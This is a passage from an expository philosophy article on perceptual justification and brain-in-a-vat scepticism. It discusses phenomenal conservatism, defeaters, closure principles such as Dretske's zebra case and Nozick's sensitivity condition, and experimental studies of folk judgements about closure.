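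This condition helps against the sceptic because it concerns only what the experience is like, not where it came from. If you and a brain in a vat have the same experience, either you both meet the condition or neither of you does, so whether you have justification doesn't depend on hidden facts about your situation. The condition shares one difficulty with Pryor's view, which is that you may seem to be in visual contact with only the facing surface of a hand, not the whole hand.

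### Limiting the causes

Other philosophers would exclude the laundering cases by limiting how a seeming may arise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals, including these:

- Siegel, in later work, holds that an experience loses power to justify if it arises in the way that an unjustified belief with the same content could arise. Seeing gold because you want gold is like believing in gold because you want it.
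- Matthew McGrath distinguishes seemings that are simply given to us from those that we reach from other seemings by something like inference. If the pebble's looking yellow leads to its seeming to be gold, the second seeming justifies belief only if the corresponding inference between beliefs would be a good one.
- Markie requires that the seeming result from knowing how to identify the thing in question.
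- Berit Brogaard requires two reliable connections. The sensory experience must reliably lead to the seeming, and what seems to be so must reliably be true.

On Siegel's view, as Chudnoff explains in *Experience and Epistemic Structure*, Jill's experience gives her less support than usual from the start, rather than the usual amount that is then defeated. This is so even if Jill has no evidence that something has gone wrong.

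It is hard to say exactly which causes are bad. Most internalists think that a BIV's beliefs are justified, so they cannot say that Jill's experience is bad just because Jack would have looked angry to her whatever expression he had. By that test a BIV's experiences would be at least as bad, because it would have experiences as of hands whether or not there were any hands. Siegel instead compares the causes of an experience with those of an unjustified belief. This test does not count against a BIV's experiences, because a scientist who stimulates a brain is not reasoning badly on its behalf. Lyons objects that it is unclear how similar the two causal histories must be, and that if we have to appeal to reliability to decide, the view will no longer be internalist.

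A more general worry is that the novice cannot tell by reflection that his seeming has a bad cause, since the pebble may look the same to him as to the expert. If justification depends on having a seeming with no such cause, a sceptic can say that you must first have reason to think that your own beliefs and wishes did not make you seem to see hands. This is what SPJ requires for the demon, applied to wishful seeing.

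The dogmatist can refuse the demand, because a condition on justification can hold even if you have no justification for believing that it does. Siegel allows that experience may still justify beliefs *immediately* when its causes are not of the bad kind. If so, someone whose experience as of hands has an ordinary history would have justification for believing that there are hands. That justification would not rest on any antecedent reason to reject the demon hypothesis or to trust their own psychology, so SPJ would still be false.

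Siegel's and McGrath's proposals fit this reply best, since both allow that simple perceptual seemings can justify beliefs on their own, even in a BIV. Markie also wants to allow a demon's victim to have justification. But on his account, knowing how to identify gold involves background information that certain visible features indicate gold. If you need similar information to see that something is orange or solid, the sceptic can ask how you got it without already relying on your senses. It would be safer to apply Markie's limit only to propositions like "that is gold", and Chudnoff suggests a variant of this kind.

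Brogaard's limit has the opposite drawback. It requires your seemings to be reliably true, though it doesn't require you to have any background information. A BIV's seemings are not reliably true, so a BIV would have no justification for believing that there are hands, even though everything would seem to it just as it seems to you. SPJ would be false on this view too, because you could still have justification without first ruling out that you are a BIV. But a dogmatist who accepted Brogaard's limit could no longer argue for dogmatism from the intuition that you and your duplicate in the vat are equally justified.

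Any limit on hidden causes also weakens what you can conclude about your own justification. On the unrestricted principle, if you notice that there seem to be hands in front of you and you have no defeaters, you can work out that you have justification for believing in them. With the limit, you can conclude only that, if your experience has no bad cause, you have justification. This may be enough for Pryor's modest project, which allows evidence that a sceptic would reject. For example, people who hope to find their keys on the table often see that they are not there, which is some evidence that wishes do not generally control what we see.

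## Evidence and reflection that can remove the reason

On Pryor's view, someone who seems to see hands has prima facie justification for believing that there are hands. To be justified all things considered, they must also have no defeaters. The reply to the sceptic therefore depends on what counts as a defeater and whether thinking about scepticism can supply one.

### Having no defeaters

Pryor makes this condition easy to meet. He has heard philosophers claim, more often in conversation than in print, that you are justified in believing P only if you are also justified in believing that nothing defeats your justification. He thinks this confuses two claims. You do need reasons that outweigh or undermine any evidence you acquire against P, but if you have no such evidence, you don't need a further reason to believe that you have none.

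In Pryor's gas gauge example, the driver's suspicion that she is hallucinating is groundless, so it is not a defeater. If she had good grounds for the suspicion, Pryor would say that she still has prima facie justification, but that those grounds defeat it. Steup (2018), in *Destructive defeat and justificational force*, asks whether a defeater can also stop an experience from being a source of justification at all. If not, someone who knows that red light is shining on a red-looking table still has some justification for believing that the table is red, but not justification all things considered. Pryor's remark about the driver suggests he would agree that some justification remains.

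A sceptic who merely describes the demon leaves you in the same position as the driver with the groundless suspicion. You have heard of a way you could be wrong but have no sign that you are. This is why Pryor does not count a philosophical argument by itself as a defeater.

For Pryor, you must have a piece of evidence for it to defeat your justification. Kelp argues in *Internalism, phenomenal conservatism, and defeat* that the correct account of defeat must be externalist, and that cases of defeat also cause trouble for phenomenal conservatism. If Kelp is right about defeat, whether you remain justified may depend on facts you cannot discover by reflection. That would make it harder to tell whether you are justified, but the sceptic would still have to show that such defeating facts obtain when you look at your hands.

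### The ticker tape and the seven in ten

Pryor accepts that you could sometimes have to rule out a sceptical hypothesis. He imagines a ticker tape along the bottom of your visual field with the words "You are a brain in ...". You would then have positive evidence that you are a BIV, and you would have to rule this out in a non-question-begging way before you could be justified, all things considered, in believing what you see. So a requirement much like SPJ applies to someone who has seen the tape, but not to the rest of us.

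It is hard to see how that person could meet the demand. Looking around the room won't help, because the tape gives her a reason to distrust what she sees. She might remember agreeing to test a contact lens with a display in it, but without a memory like that she may have no way to meet the demand. Pryor says he has no space to discuss how to rule out a sceptical hypothesis. A dogmatist can accept that the person has no way to meet it, since the person does have evidence that something is wrong.

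Pryor finds statistical evidence more problematic. You might learn that 7 out of 10 subjects who have experiences are brains in vats, or that you are one on 7 mornings out of 10. He thinks such evidence threatens knowledge in a very different way from the arguments he answers, and he leaves the problem open, referring to Jonathan Vogel's discussion of "car-theft cases". In these cases, you remember where you parked, but you also know that thieves steal a certain number of cars every day, so it is doubtful whether you know that your car is still there.

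Unlike the tape, the statistic doesn't point to anything odd in your own experience, because all ten subjects may seem to see ordinary hands. You can hardly dismiss the statistic by pointing out that you seem to see hands, since the seven subjects in vats seem to see them too. If seven in ten are in vats, you presumably should not believe that you have hands.

Smaller figures cause more difficulty. If you learnt that one subject in ten thousand is a BIV, it would still be reasonable to believe that you have hands. But you would be a little like the person who believes that an unseen die does not show a six. You would have strong support for your belief, and it would be unclear whether you had knowledge. A sceptic can then ask why someone who has no figure at all should be better off than someone who knows that the figure is tiny. The dogmatist has to say that having no evidence for a hypothesis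 is different from having a little, even if the person without evidence has never worked out how unlikely the hypothesis is. (What probability to give the BIV hypothesis in the light of experience is a separate problem.)

The evidence itself is also unstable. You would probably learn the figure by reading or hearing a report. If that report convinces you that you are probably a BIV, you have reason to doubt that the report exists.

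### Duke's rabbit

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, describes a more ordinary case, in which a man called Duke seems to see a rabbit hop by. Duke remembers taking a pill from one of the two bottles in his medicine chest, but not which bottle. One contains aspirin and the other LSD. Vogel stipulates that LSD would not affect Duke's memory but would make his present experience a hallucination.

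Vogel uses the case to argue against Pollock's principle that if a thing looks a certain way, that is a prima facie reason to believe that it is that way. By this principle, Duke has reason to believe that there is a rabbit in front of him. If there is, he is not merely hallucinating one, so he can conclude that he took the aspirin. But his evidence about the pills is neutral, and nobody can find out in this way which pill they took.

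Pollock could answer that Duke's memory of the two bottles undercuts the support he gets from his experience, so he can't use the rabbit to show that he took aspirin. Vogel asks in a note why the belief about the rabbit should not defeat the undercutter instead, and the principle does not settle which should give way. Dogmatists need to add that you cannot use an experience to dismiss evidence that the experience itself is untrustworthy. Otherwise, someone who knows that there are red lamps in a room could reason that the wall looks red, so it is red, so the lamps are not misleading her. Pryor gets the same result by requiring a *non-question-begging* way to rule out a hypothesis that you have evidence for.

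With that addition, the dogmatist gives the right verdict on Duke. Duke has a specific reason to think he may have taken LSD, so he can't dismiss that possibility merely because he seems to see a rabbit. It does not follow that people who have taken no pill must rule out LSD before they can trust their eyes.

Vogel objects that if the presumption in favour of experience holds only when everything seems normal, it is needed only against the hypothesis of total deception, because ordinary induction can deal with local errors by itself. You can reason that you have not been hallucinating in the past, so you are probably not hallucinating now. But your record of not hallucinating consists of past experiences that you took to be accurate, and something must have justified you in trusting them. Dogmatists can say that the presumption did, long before anyone mentioned demons. Vogel himself prefers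 a different answer to the sceptic, which is to show that the everyday view of the world explains our experience better than its rivals.

### When appearances defeat one another

Vogel's other case is harder for the dogmatist. For a while Frank has experiences like ours. Then he seems to wake up and discover that he is a strange creature in a laboratory, where equally strange experimenters are studying him. He gets used to this, then seems to wake up again, and later again. Each apparent awakening casts doubt on all the experiences he had before it.

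Vogel is unsure what Frank should believe, but doubts that Frank should place any particular confidence in his latest experiences. He also doubts that the breaks in Frank's experience are defeaters by themselves, since Frank may just live in a very strange world and has never observed that such broken experiences are false.

A dogmatist can reply that Frank's experience of the laboratory gives him reason to think that his earlier life was an illusion. After several awakenings, he has a record of convincing experiences that later seemed false, and this is evidence against the latest ones. But Frank has this record only because he trusted each awakening. If he now distrusts them all, he loses his evidence for distrusting them. His experiences undermine one another, and the seeming principle gives him no way to choose between them.

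*The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues that a similar problem arises in much more ordinary cases, especially optical illusions. It criticizes Huemer's strong view that, without defeaters, having an appearance that P is both necessary and sufficient for having a justified belief that P. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, but when you lay a ruler against them, they appear to have the same length. Each appearance is evidence against the other. Everyone thinks that the appearance with the ruler should prevail, but on the strong view only other appearances could make it prevail.

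The paper argues that the problem can be solved only by relying on justified beliefs that do not ultimately rest on appearances. It rejects solutions that appeal to differences in the strength, number or quality of the appearances, to unjustified beliefs, or to higher-order appearances (appearances about other appearances). It argues that the remaining solution would make the strong view false, and recommends that phenomenal conservatives adopt a weaker one.

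You can measure the lines several times, in several ways, and get results that agree with each other but not with the first look. This agreement favours the ruler only if you may treat agreement as a sign of truth, and on the strong view your reason to do so would also have to come from appearances. Whether that is fatal depends on whether the intellectual seeming that agreement is a sign of truth can break the tie, or is just one more appearance on the ruler's side.

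Pryor can accept the paper's conclusion, because he never claims that all justification comes from seemings. The problem matters more for Huemer, who counts intellectual seemings as well as perceptual ones. SPJ seems true to some people. If that gives them some justification for believing it, they have one seeming in favour of the sceptic's premise and another in favour of the belief that they have hands. Huemer could follow Moore and say that the belief about hands is more certain, but comparing the strength of seemings is one of the solutions the 2026 paper rejects.

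### The problem of reflective awareness

Frank's trouble comes from many conflicting experiences. But Moretti argued in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* (2018) that you can lose the justification a single seeming gives you just by thinking about where that seeming came from.

Suppose you seem to see a cat on a mat. If phenomenal conservatism is true, you have immediate justification for believing that there is a cat there. Now you turn your attention to the seeming itself, form the belief that you have it, and wonder what is causing it. It may be a cat. It may also be clever camouflage, LSD that you took by accident, a brain tumour or a demon, and then there may be no cat. What happens next depends on what else you have to go on:

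- If you have no independent justification for rejecting these other explanations, Moretti thinks that you would be at fault if you still believed in the cat. Your justification is gone.
- If you do have such justification, perhaps because a real cat is the simplest or likeliest explanation, you may still be justified. But you are now making an inference, and its premise is your *belief* that you have the seeming. The seeming no longer justifies your belief about the cat by itself.

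Moretti does not conclude that phenomenal conservatism is false. Small children cannot reflect in this way and adults seldom do, so most everyday beliefs are unaffected. He also does not think we should reflect more often, because we have so many seemings at once that checking them all would bring our thinking to a halt.

Anyone who follows the sceptic's argument must notice her experience and see that something else could have caused it. In Moretti's example, a person seems to remember having granola for breakfast, and a sceptic suggests that the world came into existence a few seconds ago, complete with her apparent memory. She replies that she doesn't need independent justification for ruling this out. According to Moretti, she didn't need it before she thought about the sceptic's suggestion, but now she does. SPJ would then be wrong about children but right about anyone who has understood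 an argument for it. That would be a serious problem for Pryor, whose modest project is to satisfy people who are already thinking about scepticism.

The obvious objection is that you can consider a hypothesis without having evidence for it. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you can remind yourself that friends sometimes lie and still have good reason to believe them. To lose that reason, you would need some sign that this friend is lying. Likewise, wondering whether you have a brain tumour is not evidence that you have one. Any adult already knows that experience can mislead, so it is hard to see what evidence reflection adds.

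Moretti answers this reply in a note, saying that once you realise your seeming has other possible explanations, the seeming intuitively stops being a good reason by itself, even if you have no evidence for any of them. But the objector denies this. The intuition is strongest when the rival explanation is realistic, such as camouflage in a place where people use it, and then you do have some evidence for it.

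In *Seeming and reflective awareness*, McAllister (2024) defends phenomenal conservatism by arguing that Moretti's problem depends on a principle he calls Fragility: once you are aware of *some* way a seeming could be wrong, it no longer justifies you unless you independently verify its reliability. He thinks awareness of possible error has this effect only when the possibility is serious. If you seem to see a dog outside, the possibility that you are in the Matrix is not plausible enough to matter. But if you didn't get a good look and you know there are coyotes around, the possibility that you saw a coyote is serious.

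McCain and Moretti, in *Defending Phenomenal Explanationism*, accept that this distinction is important but think it counts against phenomenal conservatism. They argue that your background evidence determines whether a possibility is serious, so whether a seeming justifies your belief depends on your total evidence, not just on the seeming and the absence of defeaters. They propose that a possibility is serious enough to defeat your justification when the truth of what seems to be so is no longer part of the best good-enough explanation of your total evidence.

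Phenomenal conservatives have always accepted that whether something defeats a seeming depends on background evidence. Your knowledge of the coyotes is a defeater, but it doesn't follow that someone who knows nothing about coyotes bases her belief about the dog on their absence. McAllister still needs to explain why the Matrix is not a serious possibility. If it fails to defeat your seemings only because you have good reason to think it improbable, your justification seems to rest on that reason and so not to be immediate. The dogmatist needs to say that it fails to defeat them because you have no evidence *for* it.

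In *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, McCain and Moretti try to explain why reflection alone should make a difference. They had previously argued that if a seeming kept its power to justify, you could combine it with your awareness of it to show that it was accurate, which looks illegitimate. But they recognise that a phenomenal conservative might accept that consequence. Their new explanation appeals to phenomenal force, the feeling of being able to tell that something is true. When you notice that you are only given a *representation* of a dog on the trail, they say, you still have the visual image but now experience the dog as something that may or may not be there. On their account, the seeming no longer justifies your belief because it has lost its phenomenal force.

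This is doubtful as a description of experience. If you look at your hand and remind yourself that experiences can mislead, the hand still looks present, unlike a hand you imagine. Moretti also assumes, in a 2018 paper, that someone aware of an optical illusion can still have the seeming without believing it. A seeming that persists when we know it is false should also persist when we only think it might be. McCain and Moretti could say that only the sensory image survives in both cases, but then the lines in a familiar illusion would no longer *seem* unequal, and phenomenal conservatives usually say that they do.

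McCain and Moretti's own theory, phenomenal explanationism, avoids the problem because noticing an appearance normally leaves its best explanation unchanged. On this theory, an appearance that P justifies you in believing P when the truth of P is part of the best potential explanation of the appearance, given all your evidence. You don't have to be aware that it is. But people rarely believe what they see because it explains anything. McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, points out that even if explanation gives us propositional justification, our beliefs have doxastic justification only if we base them in the right way on what justifies them. McCain and Moretti had replied to an earlier version of this challenge that a person only needs to appreciate, or be disposed to appreciate, what her evidence supports.

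Moretti also thinks his conclusion helps phenomenal conservatism. In the book chapter *Antiscepticism and easy justification*, he argues that the view does not make it too easy to justify rejecting sceptical hypotheses, because reflection removes seeming-based justification. Nobody can infer that they are not a BIV without thinking about BIVs, so if he is right, the Moorean inference loses the support of its premise just when someone tries to use it. But if considering a hypothesis is not evidence for it, the premise keeps its support and the inference still needs examining.

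### Doubts about whether one is justified

Even if reflection leaves your justification intact, you may want to know whether you have any. Critics complain that dogmatism at best explains how perception justifies beliefs about hands, and offers no answer to a sceptic who asks what entitles you to think those beliefs are justified. This is a second-order doubt because it is about whether your belief is justified, not about whether you have hands.

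Pryor answers by distinguishing having justification from being able to show that you have it, as in Audi's comparison with the small child. BonJour once held that a belief is justified only if you also have justification for believing that it has a feature that makes it justified. Pryor thinks this confuses justification with a more sophisticated status that is harder to achieve. The requirement may also lead to a regress, because your belief about that feature would need the same kind of justification.

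McCain and Moretti take up a weaker requirement suggested by Smithies, that you need only have *propositional* justification for believing that your appearance is relevant to the truth of P. You have this if an ideally rational version of you could reach that belief from the same evidence, by reflecting on the appearance and reasoning about what it supports, even if you never form the belief and couldn't. This would give the critics some of what they want without demanding too much of children. But a phenomenal conservative can use the suggestion only if Moretti's problem has a solution, since the ideal version of you is reflecting on the appearance.

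Pryor's separation has an awkward consequence for someone the sceptic has half persuaded. Suppose a student cannot find the flaw in the unsound argument from SPJ. She has no ordinary evidence that a demon is deceiving her, so on Pryor's account nothing defeats her justification for believing that she has hands. But she may have good reason to doubt that she is justified. So it seems she should think, "I have hands, but I can't tell whether it is reasonable for me to believe it."

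Some philosophers will find that combination irrational. If they are right, a good reason to doubt that you are justified is itself a defeater, and a misleading philosophical argument could give you such a reason. Pryor's decision to reserve the word "defeater" for ordinary evidence does not settle whether they are right. Even if they are, it does not follow that the student needs independent proof that her senses work. Her doubt comes from an argument, so she can remove it by finding the argument's flaw, and she may use the case against SPJ to do so.

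## Closure principles and the conclusion that one is not a brain in a vat

Suppose that an experience as of hands gives you justification for believing that you have hands, and that nothing defeats it. If you have hands, you are not a BIV, because a BIV has none. So you apparently also have a reason to believe that you are not a BIV. But this last step needs a closure principle, which takes you from reasons for one proposition to reasons for another that it entails. The seeming principle is not about entailment, and you can't apply it directly to the conclusion, because when you look down, it seems to you that there are hands, not that there is no vat. A dogmatist therefore has to rely on closure, and some versions of closure are much more plausible than others.

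### Three closure principles

On the simplest version for knowledge, if you know P, and P entails Q, then you know Q. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* points out, this is false, because you can know P, fail to notice that it entails Q, and so not even believe Q. Once we allow for this, there are three principles to consider:

- Closure of knowledge: if you know P, and you believe Q because you know that P entails Q, then you know Q.
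- Closure of justification: if you have enough justification to believe P, and you know that P entails Q, then you have enough justification to believe Q.
- Closure of reasons: if you have some reason to believe P, and you know that P entails Q, then you have some reason to believe Q.

Smith gives a more careful version of the first principle, which adds that you must still know P when you finish the deduction. Without that condition, someone who began to worry about vats halfway through, and so stopped knowing that she had hands, would be a counterexample.

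The second principle is about propositional justification, so it applies whether or not you ever draw the inference. Strengthened Closure was so implausible because it required your grounds for Q to be antecedent to your grounds for P. None of these three principles requires that.

The seeming principle implies only that you have *reason* for P, so it takes the third principle, the weakest of the three, to get from there to the conclusion that you are not a brain in a vat.

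### Raising a probability and passing a threshold

On one common account, evidence gives you a reason to believe a proposition if it makes that proposition more probable. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, distinguish this from a second relation, in which the proposition's probability given the evidence is above some threshold for rational acceptance between a half and one. The two relations behave differently when one proposition entails another.

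Suppose you draw a card from an ordinary pack without looking at it. The probability that it is the ace of hearts is 1/52, and the probability that it is red is 1/2. You then learn that it is either the ace of hearts or a black card, which leaves 27 possible cards. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises to 1/27. The probability that it is red falls to 1/27, because the ace of hearts is now the only red card it could be. You have more reason than before to believe that the card is the ace of hearts and much less to believe that it is red, although the ace of hearts must be red. So if a reason is whatever raises a probability, closure of reasons is false.

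Evidence that makes a claim more probable sometimes does the same for what the claim entails. Suppose a friend glimpses the card and says it is the ace of hearts, and this testimony makes "ace of hearts" 90 per cent likely. "Red" must then be at least 90 per cent likely too, up from 50. Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, state the general condition, which they take from Kotzen and call Dragging. If P entails Q, and the evidence makes P more probable than Q was to begin with, then the evidence raises the probability of Q as well. In the first case, the probability of "ace of hearts" rose only to 1/27, far too low to guarantee that "red" rose above a half.

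Closure of justification is safer, at least if having enough justification means having a probability above some threshold. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every case in which P is true. So whatever your evidence E is, the probability of Q given E is at least as high as the probability of P given E:

Pr(Q | E) ≥ Pr(P | E).

If P is above the threshold, so is Q. The card case is not a counterexample, because "ace of hearts" and "red" both end up at 1/27, and nobody would say that is enough justification to believe either.

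This argument works only for inferences from a single premise. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, you may have enough justification to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which you know to be false. But the inference from "I have hands" to "I am not a brain in a vat" has just one premise, so the lottery case doesn't count against it.

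Not everyone accepts that justification is a matter of high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another argument for closure of justification, which is that if P entails Q, whatever counts against Q also counts against P. This isn't quite right. Learning that the card was the ace of hearts or black counted heavily against its being red but slightly *in favour* of its being the ace of hearts, which entails that it was red. However, evidence that leaves Q improbable does leave P at least as improbable. That is enough here, because it means you could not have overwhelming evidence that you are a BIV and still be justified in believing that you have hands.

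### The zebra and the painted mule

Fred Dretske's 1970 zebra case is the best-known challenge to closure. You are at the zoo, looking at an animal in a pen marked "zebra". It looks like a zebra, and it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule cleverly painted to look like one. But you haven't checked for paint, and a painted mule would look the same to you.

Suppose, for illustration, that before you look, it is 90 per cent likely that the pen holds a zebra and 1 per cent likely that it holds a painted mule. The other 9 per cent covers an empty pen and animals that don't look like zebras. You then look and see what looks like a zebra, which rules out that 9 per cent. The probability of a zebra rises to 90/91, or about 98.9 per cent. The probability of a painted mule also rises slightly, to 1/91, so the probability that the pen doesn't hold a painted mule falls from 99 per cent to about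 98.9. The exact figures don't matter. As Roche and Shogenji note, if a painted mule would be certain to produce the experience, and neither the mule nor the experience was certain beforehand, having the experience must make the mule more likely.

So closure of reasons fails here, as it did with the card. But suppose that a probability of 95 per cent is enough for belief. After you look, both "zebra" and "not a painted mule" are above that threshold, and closure of justification holds. The zebra case casts doubt on the principle that evidence for P is also evidence for anything P entails. Closure of justification requires only that you have enough justification for Q from *some* source. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this general point to Peter Klein.

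In the example, looking at the animal gave you justification for believing that it is a zebra, but you already had whatever justification you have for believing that it is not a painted mule. "Not a painted mule" was at 99 per cent before you looked. If it had started below 95 per cent, looking could not have raised it above that level, and "zebra" could not have passed 95 per cent either.

The BIV hypothesis resembles the painted mule, because a BIV by definition has experiences as of hands. (What probabilities to give it is a separate and disputed question.) So on the probability-raising account, an experience can give you a reason to believe that you have hands but no reason to believe that you are not a BIV. A dogmatist may answer that reasons are not just whatever raises a probability. Even if that is right, closure of reasons is doubtful on other grounds. A glimpse of a deer shape in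 the fog gives you some reason to think that there is a deer, but it is hard to see how it could give you any reason to think that the thing is not a deer-shaped bush.

The seeming principle alone therefore does not give you a reason to reject the BIV hypothesis. You also need the claims that the seeming gives enough justification for belief, that nothing defeats this justification, and that closure of justification is true. Even then, it follows only that you have justification for rejecting the hypothesis, not that your experience supplied it. *Closure and transmission again* (2022) argues for distinguishing these two conclusions, partly because closure principles also govern how we coordinate and revise the beliefs we already have. Someone who is justified in believing that she has hands cannot reasonably treat whether she is a BIV as an open question. Whether she can settle that question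 by deduction from her belief that she has hands depends on transmission, which closure does not guarantee.

Dogmatists who accept closure of justification must also hold that people have some justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis. If nobody had any, it would follow that nobody had enough justification to believe that they have hands. Because dogmatists deny SPJ, they don't think that the justification for rejecting the BIV hypothesis has to come before the justification for believing that one has hands.

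### Nozick's condition and the price of denying closure

One response to the brain-in-a-vat argument is to deny closure. Dretske held that you know the animal is a zebra but do not know that it isn't a painted mule. In his view, you know P only if you have a reason for believing it that you would not have if P were false. If the pen held no zebra, it would most likely be empty or hold something like an aardvark, and you would not have your current experience. But you would still have that experience if the pen held a painted mule, so it is not the kind of reason you need to know that the animal isn't one.

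In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition, now usually called sensitivity, which concerns the belief instead of the reason. Roughly, you know P only if you would not believe P if it were false. To apply the condition, we consider the situations where P is false that are otherwise most like the actual one. If you had no hands, you would probably have lost them in an accident and noticed, so your belief that you have hands is sensitive. If you were a BIV, you would still believe that you weren't, so your belief that you are not a BIV is insensitive. On this view the sceptic is right that you do not know you are not a BIV, but common sense is right that you know you have hands, so the mistake in the three-line argument is line 2.

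The solution is tidy, but its supporters have to say that an ordinary person knows she has hands and yet does not know that she is not a BIV. Keith DeRose called such sentences abominable. Nozick also accepted that knowledge extends across known equivalences, and "I have hands" is equivalent to "I have hands and I am not a BIV". He therefore accepted that you know the whole conjunction but not its second half. The problem extends beyond sceptical hypotheses, since he also accepted that you could know that all things of some kind have a feature, infer that a particular one has it, and fail to know that it does.

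Saul Kripke's barn example is a problem for the simple form of the condition. You are driving through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and you see a real red barn. If there were no red barn there, you would not believe that there was. But if there were no *barn* there, you might be looking at a blue fake and believe that it was a barn. So on the simple condition, you would know that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn. Nozick's full theory avoids this result by taking into account the method you used to form the belief. Dretske's view also avoids the result, which he thought was an embarrassment. Yet he accepted something almost as strange, that you can know the animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule.

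Other philosophers, including Steven Luper and Ernest Sosa, keep the idea that knowledge depends on how things might have gone, but reverse the condition. You know P, roughly, if you have grounds that you would have only if P were true. In ordinary zoos, when people have experiences like yours, the animal in front of them is a zebra, and so not a painted mule. Whatever safely indicates P in this way also safely indicates everything P entails, so closure still holds. On this view, we find the sceptic's first premise tempting because we confuse the two conditions, which sound alike.

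According to Smith, the choice between scepticism and giving up closure comes from assuming that you can never know something to be false if its truth would guarantee the experiences you have. But fallibilists have little reason to accept this assumption, since they already allow that evidence can favour one proposition over a rival that fits it just as well.

Sensitivity also has little bearing on justification. A brain in a vat would believe it had hands whether or not it did, but Pryor thinks its belief could still be justified. So you could agree with Nozick about knowledge and still accept closure for justification, which is the principle the dogmatist needs.

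### Do ordinary people accept closure?

Philosophers who find the denial of closure absurd often say that closure is part of how everyone thinks about knowledge. In *An Open and Shut Case* (2015), Turri tested this claim in five online experiments. Four of them used a story in which Mr Maxwell has parked in space C8 at work. At lunchtime, an assistant asks him whether the car is in C8 and mentions that thieves sometimes steal cars. In one version Maxwell looks carefully out of the window before answering, and in the other he only thinks carefully. In both, he answers that the car is in C8 and that nobody has stolen it. In the fifth experiment, Mrs Palmer says that her computer is analysing data and that hackers have not crashed it.

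Participants judged whether the character knew the premise and whether the character knew the conclusion. The table gives the percentage who said yes to each question, except for the third experiment, which had a different format.

| Experiment | Participants | Character only thinks: premise / conclusion | Character looks: premise / conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 145 | 92 / 42 | 88 / 95 |
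| 2 (car) | 123 | 81 / 36 | 95 / 80 |
| 4 (car) | 153 | 86 / 36 | 92 / 86 |
| 5 (computer) | 160 | 81 / 50 | 87 / 92 |

In the first and fifth experiments, different people judged the premise and the conclusion. In the second and fourth, the same people judged both, and the result was much the same. The third gave 80 people four combined descriptions and asked which fitted Maxwell best. When he only thought, without looking, 25 out of 40 chose the description on which he knows that his car is in C8 but does not know that nobody has stolen it, a sentence of the kind DeRose called abominable. When he looked, only 3 out of 40 chose it.

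The fourth experiment addressed the worry that participants might not think Maxwell had drawn the inference, or that he knew a stolen car would not be in C8. Maxwell now said that his car was in C8, *so* nobody had stolen it. Among participants in the thinking version who thought he knew the connection, 61 per cent said he knew that his car was in C8, and 23 per cent said he knew that nobody had stolen it. Turri concluded that ordinary practice does not include an unrestricted closure principle, though it may include one for perceptual knowledge.

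Beebe and Monaghan, in *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology* (2018), first repeated the car experiment with 120 people and got a similar result. In the thinking version, 53 per cent gave answers that conflicted with closure, compared with 18 per cent in the looking version. But they doubted that the looking version tested closure, because people may think that Maxwell can *see* that nobody has stolen his car, without inferring it from anything.

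They therefore wrote stories in which looking could not settle the conclusion. In one, James sees a red table in a furniture shop, and his companion points out that a white table under red light would look exactly the same. James answers that the table is red, so it is not a white table lit to look red. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that James knows the table is red, and that he knows it is not a white table under red light. The averages were 5.54 and 5.14 when James went back for another look, and 5.10 and 5.02 when he only thought about it. Most people answered in line with closure in both versions.

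In their last study, Beebe and Monaghan gave Turri's stories to 254 undergraduates and 208 professional mathematicians, who are used to deductive reasoning but not to debates about scepticism. When Maxwell only thought, the undergraduates' agreement averaged 5.70 for the premise and 3.52 for the conclusion. The mathematicians' averages were 4.13 and 2.46. Beebe and Monaghan infer that the usual mistake is to credit Maxwell with knowing the premise, and that people who are better at deduction make it less often. In a 2016 online discussion of their paper, Turri pointed out that the mathematicians still rated the premise well above the conclusion. The gap is less likely to be a mistake if people with that much training show it.

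The wording may partly explain the car results. People can easily take "He knows that his car is parked in C8" to mean only that he remembers where he left it. The table case is closer to the sceptic's, since James relies on how things look and the alternative would look the same. In that case people tended to say he knew both things, whereas Dretske denies that we know both in the zebra case. Together, the studies make it hard to claim that nobody outside philosophy could accept a failure of closure. But they all tested judgements about knowledge, and none mentioned vats. They don't affect the argument that if P is probable enough to believe, so is anything P entails.

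### Not handless, or not envatted at all

Even if closure of justification does take you from having hands to not being a BIV, you may not have gained much. In *Closure on Skepticism*, Roush compares the conclusion with the remark "I don't have a wife I can talk to", with heavy stress on "talk". The remark contains the words "I don't have a wife", but the speaker could still be married. Similarly, "I am not a handless brain in a vat" is consistent with being a brain in a vat that has hands, so it should not reassure you if you were worried that your whole world might be an illusion.

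You would like to know that you are not envatted *at all*, and Roush looks for a premise that would entail this. Adding feet and other body parts to the premise does not help, because the captives in *The Matrix* have complete bodies. Nor is it enough that your hands are properly connected to your experience, so that you really feel and move them. Someone playing a video game really controls the joystick, yet everything on the screen is unreal. That remains true even if we extend the joystick to surround the player's whole body and put a real table under the player's elbows. However many real objects the premise lists, it leaves something out, such as whether the closed closet door opens onto outer space.

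A general premise would entail that you are not envatted, for example that apart from correctable errors, things are much as they appear. But this comes close to saying that you are not systematically deceived. If you knew it, it would be no surprise that you also knew you were not envatted. Roush thinks the sceptic always faces this trade-off. The premises we obviously know do not entail anything we obviously don't know, and premises strong enough to entail that we are not envatted are not ones we obviously know.

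A dogmatist who hopes to prove that there is no vat faces a trade-off that is just as awkward. Experience may give you immediate justification for believing that there is a hand here and a table there, but it does not present you in the same way with the general proposition that things are much as they appear. You cannot safely reach that proposition by adding up particular beliefs either. If you had a hundred independent beliefs, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all were true would be only about 37 per cent.

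Roush concludes, reassuringly, that if you don't know you are not envatted, this threatens only beliefs that are incompatible with being envatted, and your belief that you have hands is not one of them. This is right, but the sceptic can go back to the handless version and ask what entitles you to believe that you have hands. It is trivial that you are not a handless BIV given that you have hands, just as it is trivial that a zebra is not a painted mule, so pointing this out does not answer the sceptic's question.

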